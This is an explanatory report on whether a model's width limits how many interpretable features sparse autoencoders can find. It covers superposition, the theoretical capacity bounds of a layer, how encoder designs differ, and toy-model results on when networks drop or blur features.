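# Does model size limit how many features a sparse autoencoder finds? Capacity limits and design choices

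## What is being counted when researchers count a model's features?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to split a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret. Ideally each part corresponds to one property of the text, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or the fact that a passage is in French. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers the computations inside neural networks. Papers in the field often report how many interpretable parts, or features, an autoencoder found, and the count tends to be lower for small models than for large ones. The count depends on the model, the autoencoder and the test for interpretability, so a low count can't be explained by looking at the model alone.

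### Activation vectors and model width

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, and changes that list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer reads the vector through a linear map and adds its result back. The vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

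The number of coordinates in this vector is the model width, written m. Elhage and colleagues say it ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Models of different overall sizes can have the same width. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders for the Qwen family of language models, covers one model with 1.7 billion parameters and another with 30 billion, both with a width of 2,048.

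The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every layer's weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically. A single coordinate therefore reveals little, and researchers look for meaningful directions in the space instead.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too loose, since an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" would qualify. Counting only concepts that humans understand excludes properties that a model represents but people have not recognized. Their preferred definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admit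 is slightly circular. It also makes comparisons across model sizes odd, because a larger model sets the standard for what a smaller one could have represented.

Most work in the area adds the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation vector h is then a weighted sum,

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i, xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, and n is the total number of features. On any one token almost all of the xᵢ are zero. The assumption may not hold everywhere: Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, discuss evidence that some models arrange days and months around a circle, which no single direction captures, though the interpretation is in dispute.

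If all feature directions had to be at right angles to each other, a model of width m could hold at most m features. In superposition, a model stores more than m features by using directions that overlap. Shi and colleagues give an example with m = 2, where three arrows of length 1 extend from the centre of a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each arrow is the direction of one feature, which is read by projecting the activation vector onto that arrow.

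Suppose only feature A is present, at strength 1. The projection onto A's arrow is 1, and the projections onto B's and C's arrows are −½ each. Setting negative projections to zero then gives the correct strengths of all three features from only two coordinates. If A and B are both present at strength 1, their arrows add up to a vector pointing directly away from C. The projections are ½, ½ and −1, so A and B each appear at half their real strength. If all three features are present equally, their arrows cancel and the vector is zero. The vector is also zero when no feature is present, so no method can distinguish these two cases from the vector alone.

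This error from other active features is called interference, and it is tolerable only when features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues observed the effect of this condition by training small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two coordinates. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in opposing pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does, but this does not establish how many of them a model can use.

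### How a sparse autoencoder works

Under superposition, researchers can observe the sum h but not the terms that were added to produce it. They use a sparse autoencoder to try to recover those terms. They run the language model over a large body of text, record the activation vectors at a chosen layer, and train a two-layer network to reconstruct each vector from a few active units. These units are called latents rather than features because a latent may not match anything the model represents.

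The first layer, the encoder, multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix of learned weights and adds a bias, which produces one number for each latent. A sparsity rule then sets most of these numbers to zero. Each latent also has a direction in activation space, and the second layer, the decoder, adds up the directions of the latents that remain active, each scaled by its number. In symbols,

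z = σ(Wₑx + b),  x̂ = W_d z + c,

where σ is the sparsity rule, z holds the latent activations and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Sparse autoencoder designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and added a training penalty proportional to the sum of the latent activations (an L1 penalty). The penalty pushes weak activations to zero, but it also pushes strong ones below their correct values.

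Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK rule keeps only the k largest latent activations on each token, so the researcher sets the sparsity directly. A token in a simple sentence fragment then gets the same number of latents as a token in a dense passage of legal text.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. Each latent learns its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The training penalty depends on how many latents are active, not how strongly they activate. An encoder's output for a feature is often still slightly positive when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets these false positives through, but a threshold can remove them. On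 Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK autoencoders at the same sparsity, and human raters found their latents about equally interpretable.

With a fixed number of latents, increasing sparsity generally reduces reconstruction accuracy. But accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder has succeeded. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by placing latents everywhere in the space, without finding any structure.

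Many latents also stop activating during training and never recover. A latent is usually counted as dead if it does not activate over 10 million tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and found that 2, 35 and 65 percent of the latents were dead, respectively. The share depends heavily on the training method. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent dead latents without countermeasures, but only 7 percent in a 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 after they changed the starting weights and trained dead latents to predict what the live ones had failed to reconstruct.

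### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

The number of features that the model represents, n, is the quantity of real interest, and for a trained language model nobody knows it.

The dictionary size (D) is the number of latents in the autoencoder. Researchers choose this number, commonly as a multiple of the model width. In *Qwen-Scope* the multiple is usually 16, but one model of width 2,048 has two dictionaries, one with about 32,000 latents and one with about 128,000. The model is the same in both cases, so the larger dictionary does not mean that the model has more features.

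Researchers can also count the latents that ever fire. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, about 12 million of the 34 million latents did. But a latent that fires can still respond to a mix of unrelated things, and several such latents can split one feature among them, so this count does not give n either.

Finally, some latents pass a test for responding to one specific thing. This report calls them clean features, and their number the feature count. The tests vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from sample texts, then use that description to predict where the latent would fire on other texts. They scored the latent by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another scored 0.57, though the language model described it as responding to the number 5 and also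 to some personal names and nouns, so a latent that responds to several things can still get a respectable score. Templeton and colleagues tested specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the latent fires. They had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of a few selected latents. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments. Whether a latent looks clean can therefore depend on the minimum activation strength researchers choose to consider.

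### Fewer clean features in smaller models

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of one design on four language models and counted the latents whose activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts. This is a lenient test of cleanness because it checks that a latent fires strongly and repeatedly, but not that the contexts share a meaning. The counts for the smallest and largest of the four models differ sharply:

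| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model width (m) | 896 | 4,096 |
| Features represented (n) | unknown | unknown |
| Dictionary size (D) | 7,168 | 32,768 |
| Latents that fired at least once | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| Feature count | 433 | 14,022 |
| Yield (feature count ÷ D) | 6% | 43% |

Dead latents cannot explain the gap, because nearly every latent in both dictionaries fired. Dictionary size alone cannot explain it either, because the larger dictionary has under five times as many latents and would have produced about 2,000 clean features at the small model's yield. Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more separable structure. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed sparsity, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, which suggests the same conclusion without relying on a test of cleanness.

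However, the small model's count of 433 is less than half its width, so it is plainly not the number of directions that fit into the model's activation space. Four kinds of explanation remain possible.

A capacity limit is a shortage of width or parameters that makes a model drop or blur features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) produced one in a toy model with 10,000 features in *Emergent phases of superposition*. Below a critical width, training left some features with almost no representation, and it favoured the common features when frequencies differed.

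A design choice is a decision about architecture or training objective that changes how a model arranges its features at equal capacity. One candidate is the mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found that models with a smaller share of active experts came closer to one feature per unit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also found that single-neuron probes often detected a concept almost perfectly in mixture-of-experts models but performed poorly in dense models, which run every neuron on every token. Both findings concern the models' own units, and a sparse autoencoder would not necessarily find more features in a model whose units each represent fewer features.

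A training difference means that a model has learned different features because of its data, the length of its training or distillation (training on another model's outputs). One way to look for such differences is the crosscoder in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of latents for several saved stages of a model's training. Features specific to the later stages then stand out, even though the model's width and architecture haven't changed.

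A measurement effect comes from the autoencoder or the test, not the model. On Llama-3.2-1B, Zeng and colleagues counted 2,916 clean features with a standard TopK autoencoder and 5,319 with their own design, which chooses which layer to analyse for each token. Both counts used the same dictionary size and the same test.

These explanations could all be true, and the comparison in the table doesn't rule any of them out. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B differ in width, but they also come from different developers and were trained on different data. The autoencoder for the larger model also kept 128 latents active per token, compared with 32 for the smaller. The causes can compound. A narrow model has to store its features with more overlap, which makes them harder for an autoencoder to separate, so limited capacity in the model may also cause the autoencoder to miss features that the model does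 represent.

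## How many features can a layer of a given width hold?

Published answers range from m, the layer's width, to numbers that grow exponentially with m. They don't contradict each other because they refer to different quantities: how many directions fit into the space, how many features have strengths that a given procedure can read back from the activation vector, or how many new features a network can compute. Most of the answers also depend on k, the number of features active at once, and on how much error is acceptable.

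### Counting directions

The limit of m features for directions at right angles is exact, but it applies only to a model that tolerates no overlap.

Allowing a little overlap raises the number enormously. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard argument based on random directions. Set each coordinate of each direction to +1/√m or −1/√m by a coin toss, so that every direction has length 1. The overlap of two directions is their inner product, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is the average of m random signs, so it is usually close to 0, and the probability that its size exceeds some limit μ is at most 2·exp(−mμ²/2). With n directions there are about n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds the limit is at most n²·exp(−mμ²/2). While this number stays below 1, a set of n directions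 without a larger overlap must exist. The argument therefore guarantees about

n = exp(mμ²/4)

directions. For μ = 0.2, that is about 7,800 directions at width 896, 780 million at width 2,048 and 6 × 10¹⁷ at width 4,096. Doubling the width squares the number. But for μ = 0.1 the formula guarantees only 9 directions at width 896, fewer than the 896 orthogonal ones that exist anyway. Exponential growth can thus be worth nothing at a realistic width if the permitted overlap is small.

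The Welch bound, a result from 1974, gives the smallest overlap that n directions can achieve. If n is larger than m and all directions have length 1, at least one pair must overlap by

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

or more, ignoring the sign. To derive it, write all the overlaps into an n × n table. The diagonal entries are all 1, because each direction overlaps completely with itself, so they add up to n. Since the directions lie in m dimensions, the table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes), and these also add up to n. Their squares add up to at least n²/m, which happens when all m are equal. The squared eigenvalues have the same total as the squared entries of the table. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n for the n(n − 1) overlaps between different directions. Dividing gives their average square, and the largest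 overlap can't be smaller than the average.

When the number of directions n is much larger than the layer width m, the Welch bound approaches 1/√m and hardly depends on n. It therefore limits how cleanly directions can be separated but not how many there can be. Random directions also have a typical overlap of about 1/√m, so on average they are close to the best possible arrangement. The bound applies equally to all pairs, whether or not the two features ever occur together.

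Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe how features divide up the available dimensions. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, with any length, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, and overlap lowers the value. For the three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane, each overlap is −½, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. In general the total can't exceed m.

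This budget doesn't limit n, because the shares can be arbitrarily small. In the toy model that Scherlis and colleagues solve, the best allocation gives the most important features a whole dimension each and the least important ones nothing. Features in between share dimensions if features are sparse enough. Shi and colleagues point out that a capacity share describes only how directions are arranged and doesn't determine how accurately the feature can be recovered.

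Features can be read without error even when their directions overlap strongly. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction a feature adds to the activation vector from the probe, the direction used to read the feature. Suppose feature A adds (1, 0) and feature B adds (1, 1), only 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and the probe (0, 1) gives 0 for A and 1 for B, so each probe reads its own feature without interference from the other. A probe has to be nearly at right angles to the directions the other features add, but those added directions may be close together. With more features than dimensions, however, no choice of probes can remove all the interference.

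### Two features in one coordinate

Shi and colleagues use the smallest possible case to show that how features are read matters as much as how they are arranged. Features A and B are each present independently with probability p, and have strength 1 when present. The layer has a single coordinate, h = A − B. A ReLU readout estimates A as h when h is positive and as 0 otherwise, and it estimates B in the same way from −h.

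| Features present | Probability | h | Estimates of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 and 0, correct |
| A only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 and 0, correct |
| B only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 and 1, correct |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0 and 0, both wrong |

The readout fails only when both features are present, so the average squared error for each feature is p². A feature's variance is p(1 − p), and the share of it that the readout explains is

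R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p).

This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. As the features become rarer, one coordinate gets closer to holding two of them perfectly.

A linear readout can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. The best one explains a share of the feature's variance equal to the squared correlation between the feature and h. If each feature has variance v, then h has variance 2v, because A and B are independent, and its covariance with A is v. The squared correlation is v²/(v × 2v) = ½, however rare the features are. A linear readout loses half the variance of each feature, or v in total. Storing only A and always guessing the average for B would lose the same amount, so overlap does not reduce the error. With the ReLU, the total error is 2p², which is less than v whenever p is below one third.

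The linear result generalizes. Shi and colleagues show that for n independent features of equal variance, any linear readout from a layer of width m leaves at least n − m features' worth of variance unexplained. Measured by average squared error, then, the layer again holds only m features. But this measure is harsh for sparse features, because small errors on thousands of absent features add up. A threshold can remove many of those errors, and then each reading only needs to fall on the correct side of it.

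### Reading many features back

Compressed sensing is the study of how to reconstruct a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. For a language model, the list contains the strengths of all n features, at most k of them nonzero, and the measurements are the m coordinates of the activation vector. Reconstruction requires a width m proportional to k log(n/k), with a constant that depends on the details.

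The expression comes from a counting argument. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) consider features that are only on or off. Let N be the number of possible sets of k active features out of n. Each measurement counts the active features in a random subset, chosen by a coin toss for each feature. Any two sets differ in at least one feature, and at most one outcome of that feature's toss gives both sets the same count. A measurement therefore fails to tell them apart with probability at most ½, and 3 log₂N independent measurements all fail with probability at most 1/N³. There are fewer than N² pairs of sets, so some choice of measurements separates every pair. Since log N is roughly k log(n/k), this number of measurements gives the required width.

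This argument shows that the activation vector identifies the active features, but not how to find them without trying every set. Basis pursuit is a practical way to find them. Among all the lists of feature strengths that would produce the observed vector, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the feature directions are known and suitably arranged, it recovers every combination of up to k features exactly at a width of order k log(n/k). Random directions are usually arranged suitably. The three arrows in a plane are not, even though they are as far apart as possible, because they can cancel. Elhage and colleagues note that such algorithms are far more powerful than one layer of a network, so they use the compressed-sensing result as an upper bound on superposition in their toy models, not as an estimate.

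A linear readout needs much more width if it has to work for every combination of k features. Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log n suffices for n features. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features of strength at most 1 can change any reading by at most ε. Setting the maximum overlap μ to ε/k in the formula for random directions gives a sufficient width of about 4k² ln(n)/ε².

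Their lower bound is nearly as large, of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). If the layer were narrower, every sufficiently large group of features would contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. With so many such pairs, at least 2k features would interfere with the reading of a single feature. At least k of them would push that reading in the same direction, and activating those k together would produce an error above ε. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't help in this setting. Garg and colleagues show that if such a readout separates present from absent features on every input, a linear readout with a threshold does too.

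The factor k² comes from guarding against the worst combination. If each active feature contributes an error of about 1/√m and all the errors have the same sign, they add up to k/√m, and keeping the total below ε takes a width of k²/ε². If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel. The total is then about √(k/m), which takes a width of only k/ε². Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, makes this precise for random directions and an active set chosen independently of them. Without noise, a width of

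(2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

is enough for all n readings to be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, reach the same scale for a ReLU readout with a suitable bias. They prove that it identifies randomly chosen active features with high probability when their number is up to the order of m/log n.

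The standard of correctness can matter more than the arrangement of the directions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer that has to report, for every pair of features, whether both are present. For the average output to be correct, the width only has to grow faster than k. Getting every output right takes a width of order k log n on a typical input, and k² log n on every possible input. In one of the paper's simulations, 85 percent of inputs produced at least one wrong output, although the expected fraction of wrong outputs was below 10⁻²¹. The threshold also matters, because for large widths, one set halfway between "absent" and "present" allows only the fourth root of the number of features that a well-chosen threshold allows. The same is true when the layer only has to read features back.

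### A worked example at three widths

Suppose a model represents n = 100,000 features, of which k = 50 are active on each token. These values are made up for illustration. The width 896 is from Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4,096 is from Llama-3.1-8B, and 2,048 lies between them.

| | m = 896 | m = 2,048 | m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible largest overlap (Welch bound) | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Largest possible average capacity share (m/n) | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
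| Interference if 50 overlaps of the Welch size all add up | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.77 |
| Typical interference, √(k/m) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

A feature that is present has strength 1. Aligned interference would overwhelm it at the two smaller widths, but typical interference is well below 1 at all three.

With natural logarithms and the constants omitted, the sparse-recovery scale k log(n/k) is about 380, and the scale for linear readout of every combination, k² log n, is about 29,000. All three widths fall between these numbers. But the numbers are not limits, and the missing constants can be large, so the comparison doesn't show that a clever algorithm could recover all 100,000 features from these layers while a linear readout could not. With a permitted error of ½, the random construction of Garg and colleagues requires a width of about 460,000. That guarantee is useless here, because a width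 of 100,000 would already give every feature its own direction. Their lower bound for approximate readout doesn't apply either, because with these values of n and k it requires a permitted error of more than 2.5, and the features have strengths of at most 1.

Vompa's formula includes its constant, so it gives specific numbers. For an error of ½ and a failure probability of 10 percent, a width of about 5,800 is sufficient. The formula guarantees up to 35 active features at a width of 4,096, 17 at 2,048 and 7 at 896, though a layer may do better.

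A rough calculation assumes random directions, 50 active features of strength 1, and normally distributed interference with standard deviation √(k/m). It also assumes an encoder with the exact directions of all 100,000 features, which keeps the 50 strongest readings. At a width of 4,096, the encoder should select essentially all 50 active features. At 2,048 it should select about 49, and at 896 about 36, with 14 absent features in place of the rest. The narrow layer would therefore appear to hold fewer features than the wide one, even though both store the same features. Basis pursuit might still find the missing 14, since 896 is above the scale of 380, but this is only suggestive without the constant that multiplies that scale.

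Real models could do better or worse than this. Training can arrange directions so that features which often occur together interfere less, and a learned probe can differ from the direction the feature adds. But an autoencoder has to learn the directions from data, and weakly active features are harder to detect than features of strength 1.

### What kind of readout a sparse autoencoder uses

The compressed sensing literature calls the procedure that reads features back a decoder, but in a sparse autoencoder the encoder does this job. Shi and colleagues classify the ReLU encoder as a linear map followed by a nonlinearity on each output, and JumpReLU fits the same description. TopK differs slightly because whether TopK keeps a latent depends on the other latents, but it still ranks the outputs of a single linear map. Vompa places both ReLU and TopK encoders in the linear-readout regime.

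The nonlinearity still matters, since it raised the explained variance from half to nearly all in the example with two features in one coordinate. Garg and colleagues found that a ReLU brings no large gain, but their result requires the readout to be correct on every combination of features, and the ReLU readout in the example fails when both features are present. Neither result shows that a standard encoder can match basis pursuit, which adjusts all its estimates together until they account for the activation vector.

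Some autoencoders encode an activation vector in several steps. Vompa tested one that starts from a TopK encoder and repeatedly corrects its estimates using the part of the vector still unexplained. Another uses matching pursuit, which finds one latent, subtracts its contribution and then looks for the next. On the image model CLIP, with 32 active latents, the explained variance was 0.76 for both methods, compared with 0.70 for ordinary TopK. On the language model Qwen3-4B, all the encoders explained about 99.9 percent of the variance, but replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions increased its prediction loss by 0.100 for TopK, 0.041 for matching pursuit and 0.132 for sixteen rounds of correction. So a one-step encoder can miss recoverable structure, but extra steps don't reliably find it, and Vompa did not count clean features.

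A model's own layers face a similar restriction, because a neuron in the next layer also reads the activation vector through a linear map followed by a nonlinearity. If one neuron can detect a feature in a single step, an autoencoder's encoder could in principle detect it too. For there to be a larger gap between the features a model uses and those an autoencoder can find, the model would have to untangle features over several layers. Vompa considers this possible but calls the connection to real language models speculative.

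### Storing features and computing with them

Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing new features takes far more resources than storing existing ones. Their main example is a network that takes on/off features and must compute a specified list of n′ pairwise ANDs, each of which is on when both of its inputs are on. Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition.

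The lower bound again comes from counting. Suppose one architecture must be able to produce the n′ outputs in any order, depending on how its parameters are set. Each of the n′! orders needs different parameter settings, so the parameters must hold about n′ log n′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight can store a number of bits proportional to m². Its width must therefore be at least of order √(n′ log n′), so a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some mistakes. They also construct a network of width √n′ · log n′, up to a constant, that computes the outputs exactly, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. By comparison, representing n′ sparse features without computing them can take a width of only order log n′.

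For n′ = 100,000, the lower bound without its constant is about 1,070, between the two smaller widths in the worked example, but the comparison means little because the example has 50 active features and Adler and Shavit's bound already holds with two. The bound also applies to an architecture that can be set to compute any function in a large family, and a network built for one particular function can be smaller. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a network that computes the ANDs of all pairs of s inputs with roughly s^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each neuron detects whether at least two inputs in a random subset are active, and the average of all the neurons whose subsets contain a given pair shows whether both inputs in that pair are active. The number of outputs grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons, which exceeds m²/log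 m. This is compatible with the bound because the network's list of outputs is fixed in advance.

Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes. If that carries over to language models, two models of the same width could have quite different numbers of features to store. For example, the 1.7-billion and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models both have a width of 2,048. Their residual streams would have the same capacity, but the larger model would have more parameters for computing features and writing them to the stream.

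### Why width alone sets no ceiling

Researchers use the word "capacity" for all of these quantities, and also for the amount of information that the coordinates can carry. If each coordinate can take 256 distinguishable values, it carries 8 bits, and a layer of width 896 carries 7,168 bits. Identifying which 50 of 100,000 features are active takes only about 616 bits. With unlimited precision, even a single coordinate could carry any amount of information, so this kind of capacity depends on precision as much as on width.

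| Meaning of "capacity" | Relation to width m | What it assumes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions | At most m | No overlap | How many features fit with overlap |
| Nearly orthogonal directions | Exponential in mμ² | A permitted overlap μ | Whether sums of features are readable |
| Smallest overlap (Welch bound) | About 1/√m when n is much larger than m | Directions of equal length | Any maximum for n |
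| Capacity shares | Total at most m | Only the feature directions | Any maximum for n, or accurate recovery |
| Sparse recovery | m of order k log(n/k) | Known, suitably arranged directions and an optimization algorithm | That a network layer or a standard autoencoder can do the same |
| Linear readout, every input | m of order k² log n | At most k active features and a fixed permitted error | That typical inputs need this much width |
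| Linear readout, typical input | m of order k log n is enough | Random or similarly well-spread directions | Correct readings for every combination |
| Distinguishable states | m × bits per coordinate | A fixed precision | That the stored information is usable |
| Computed features | At most of order m²/log m | Fixed depth and bits per weight, and any function in a family | A limit for one particular function |

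Only the first row's maximum number of features depends on width alone, and it assumes no superposition. Every other maximum also depends on at least one other quantity, such as the permitted overlap, the number of active features or the precision.

Of these, the number of active features, k, is especially important for comparing models. If k stays fixed, the number of features that a layer can hold grows exponentially with width. But Elhage and colleagues point out that k grows with the number of features if each is active with a fixed probability. In the example, each feature is active on one token in 2,000. If a model learned another 100,000 features that were equally common, 100 would be active on each token, and the sparse-recovery scale would double from 380 to 760. If the new features were so rare that k stayed close to 50, the scale would rise only to about 415. A layer of width 4,096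 could therefore hold only about 4.6 times as many features as one of width 896 if the additional features are equally common, or vastly more if they are rare.

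## What does a trained model drop or blur when it is too small?

A layer's capacity depends on the best possible arrangement of feature directions. Training may not find that arrangement, and it reduces prediction error rather than the number of lost features. A model that is too small can drop a feature, leaving no trace of it in the activation vector, or blur it, so that other active features interfere with reading it. The difference matters for counting features because a better autoencoder might still recover a blurred feature, but no autoencoder can find a dropped one.

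### The cost of keeping a feature

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a small network whose only task is to store features. The input x is a list of n feature strengths. The network compresses this list into m coordinates, h = Wx, using a matrix W with one column per feature. It then reconstructs the list with the same matrix, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of learned biases. Training minimizes the squared difference between y and x, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance. A feature's column has a length near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't.

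Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and wᵢ is its column. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. The ReLU makes overlap cheaper by removing negative readings, and a negative bias can remove small positive ones too.

In the earlier example of two equally important features in one coordinate, sharing gave a lower error than dropping one feature if each was present with a probability p below 1/3. If an error in B matters only a tenth as much as an error in A, sharing gives a total weighted error of 1.1p² and dropping B gives 0.1p(1 − p). Keeping B therefore lowers the error only if p is below 1/12.

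Elhage and colleagues trained networks over a range of feature sparsities and importances and found sharp boundaries between three outcomes: the network ignores the extra feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it its own dimension. With many equally important features, doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned.

### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues examined the same kind of network with n = 10,000 features and widths from 10 upwards. All features were equally important, and each was active with probability 0.005, so an average of k = 50 were active at once. Active features had random strengths between 0 and 2. Every training step used new random inputs, and training for longer than 30,000 steps changed nothing, so the results are not due to too little data or training.

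In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with directions of almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two. Even these networks represented more features than they had coordinates. Wider networks represented more features, until all 10,000 were represented. Guo and colleagues treat networks of width 350 and above as representing every feature, which at width 350 means about 29 features per coordinate.

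Comparing two kinds of error gives the critical width, the width at which this happens. If the network drops a feature, the best it can do is always output the feature's average strength. The squared error is then about (4/3)p, where p = k/n is the probability that the feature is active and 4/3 is the average square of an active feature's strength. This error doesn't depend on the width.

If the network represents all the features, each reading contains interference from about k active ones. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, the lowest value the Welch bound allows when n is much larger than m, so the variance of the interference is about 4k/(3m). Most features are inactive at any moment, but the interference would make many of them appear active. A negative bias prevents this, and its best size is about √(2 ln(n/k)) standard deviations of the interference.

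But the bias also lowers the readings of active features. Longer feature directions compensate on average, but weak features still read too low and strong ones too high. This leaves a squared error of about a quarter of the squared bias whenever the feature is active. Ignoring smaller terms, representing a feature costs

p × ¼ × 2 ln(n/k) × 4k/(3m) = (2/3) · p · (k/m) · ln(n/k).

This equals the cost of dropping the feature when m = ½ k ln(n/k). However, each additional feature also adds interference to all the others. The total interference cost grows with the square of the number of represented features, so the last feature to join costs twice the average. The critical width is therefore twice as large:

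m* = k ln(n/k).

For 10,000 features with 50 active, the formula gives a critical width of about 265, somewhat below the 350 from the experiments. The derivation assumes that interference is already small, which isn't quite true near the transition. The formula also implies that more variable feature strengths raise the critical width, but in the experiments they lowered it. Guo and colleagues could reproduce that trend only by solving their approximation numerically. The formula is better for showing how the critical width grows than for predicting its exact value. It has the same form as the sparse-recovery scale from compressed sensing.

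Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features. In this range, the loss is proportional to the number of active features, and a little extra width barely reduces it. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference. Doubling the width then halves the loss, and doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it.

In the earlier worked example, with 100,000 features and 50 active, the formula gives a critical width of 380. A toy network of width 896 would therefore represent every feature, but with 4.6 times the interference loss of a network of width 4,096. The narrower network would start dropping features once about 135 were active, and the wider one at about 860. With these invented numbers, a small model would blur features but not drop any. Whether this holds for a real model depends on how many of its features are active, which nobody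 knows.

Real features also differ in frequency. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 active features on average and frequencies that fell with rank, so that the most common feature was about five times as frequent as the average. As the width increased, the network represented the common features first and the rare ones last, because dropping a feature adds error in proportion to its frequency. Common features also took up more of the space and had less interference. Rare features are therefore more likely to be dropped, and more likely to be blurred if the network keeps them.

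These experiments covered only moderate differences in frequency, and the features were mostly independent. In language, features come in clusters, so a passage of legal text activates many related features together. Shi and colleagues point out that features that often occur together may need separate directions or may even help reconstruct each other. The critical width of a language model could therefore be higher or lower than the formula suggests.

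### Does width limit real language models?

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a similar toy network to predict how a language model's loss depends on its width. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights at every step. With strong weight decay, the network stored only the most common features, and its loss matched the total frequency of the features it dropped. When they reversed the rule so that it pushed directions towards a length of 1, the network represented all the features. The training rule can therefore determine whether a network of a given width drops features, so a missing feature does not prove that the model had no room for it.

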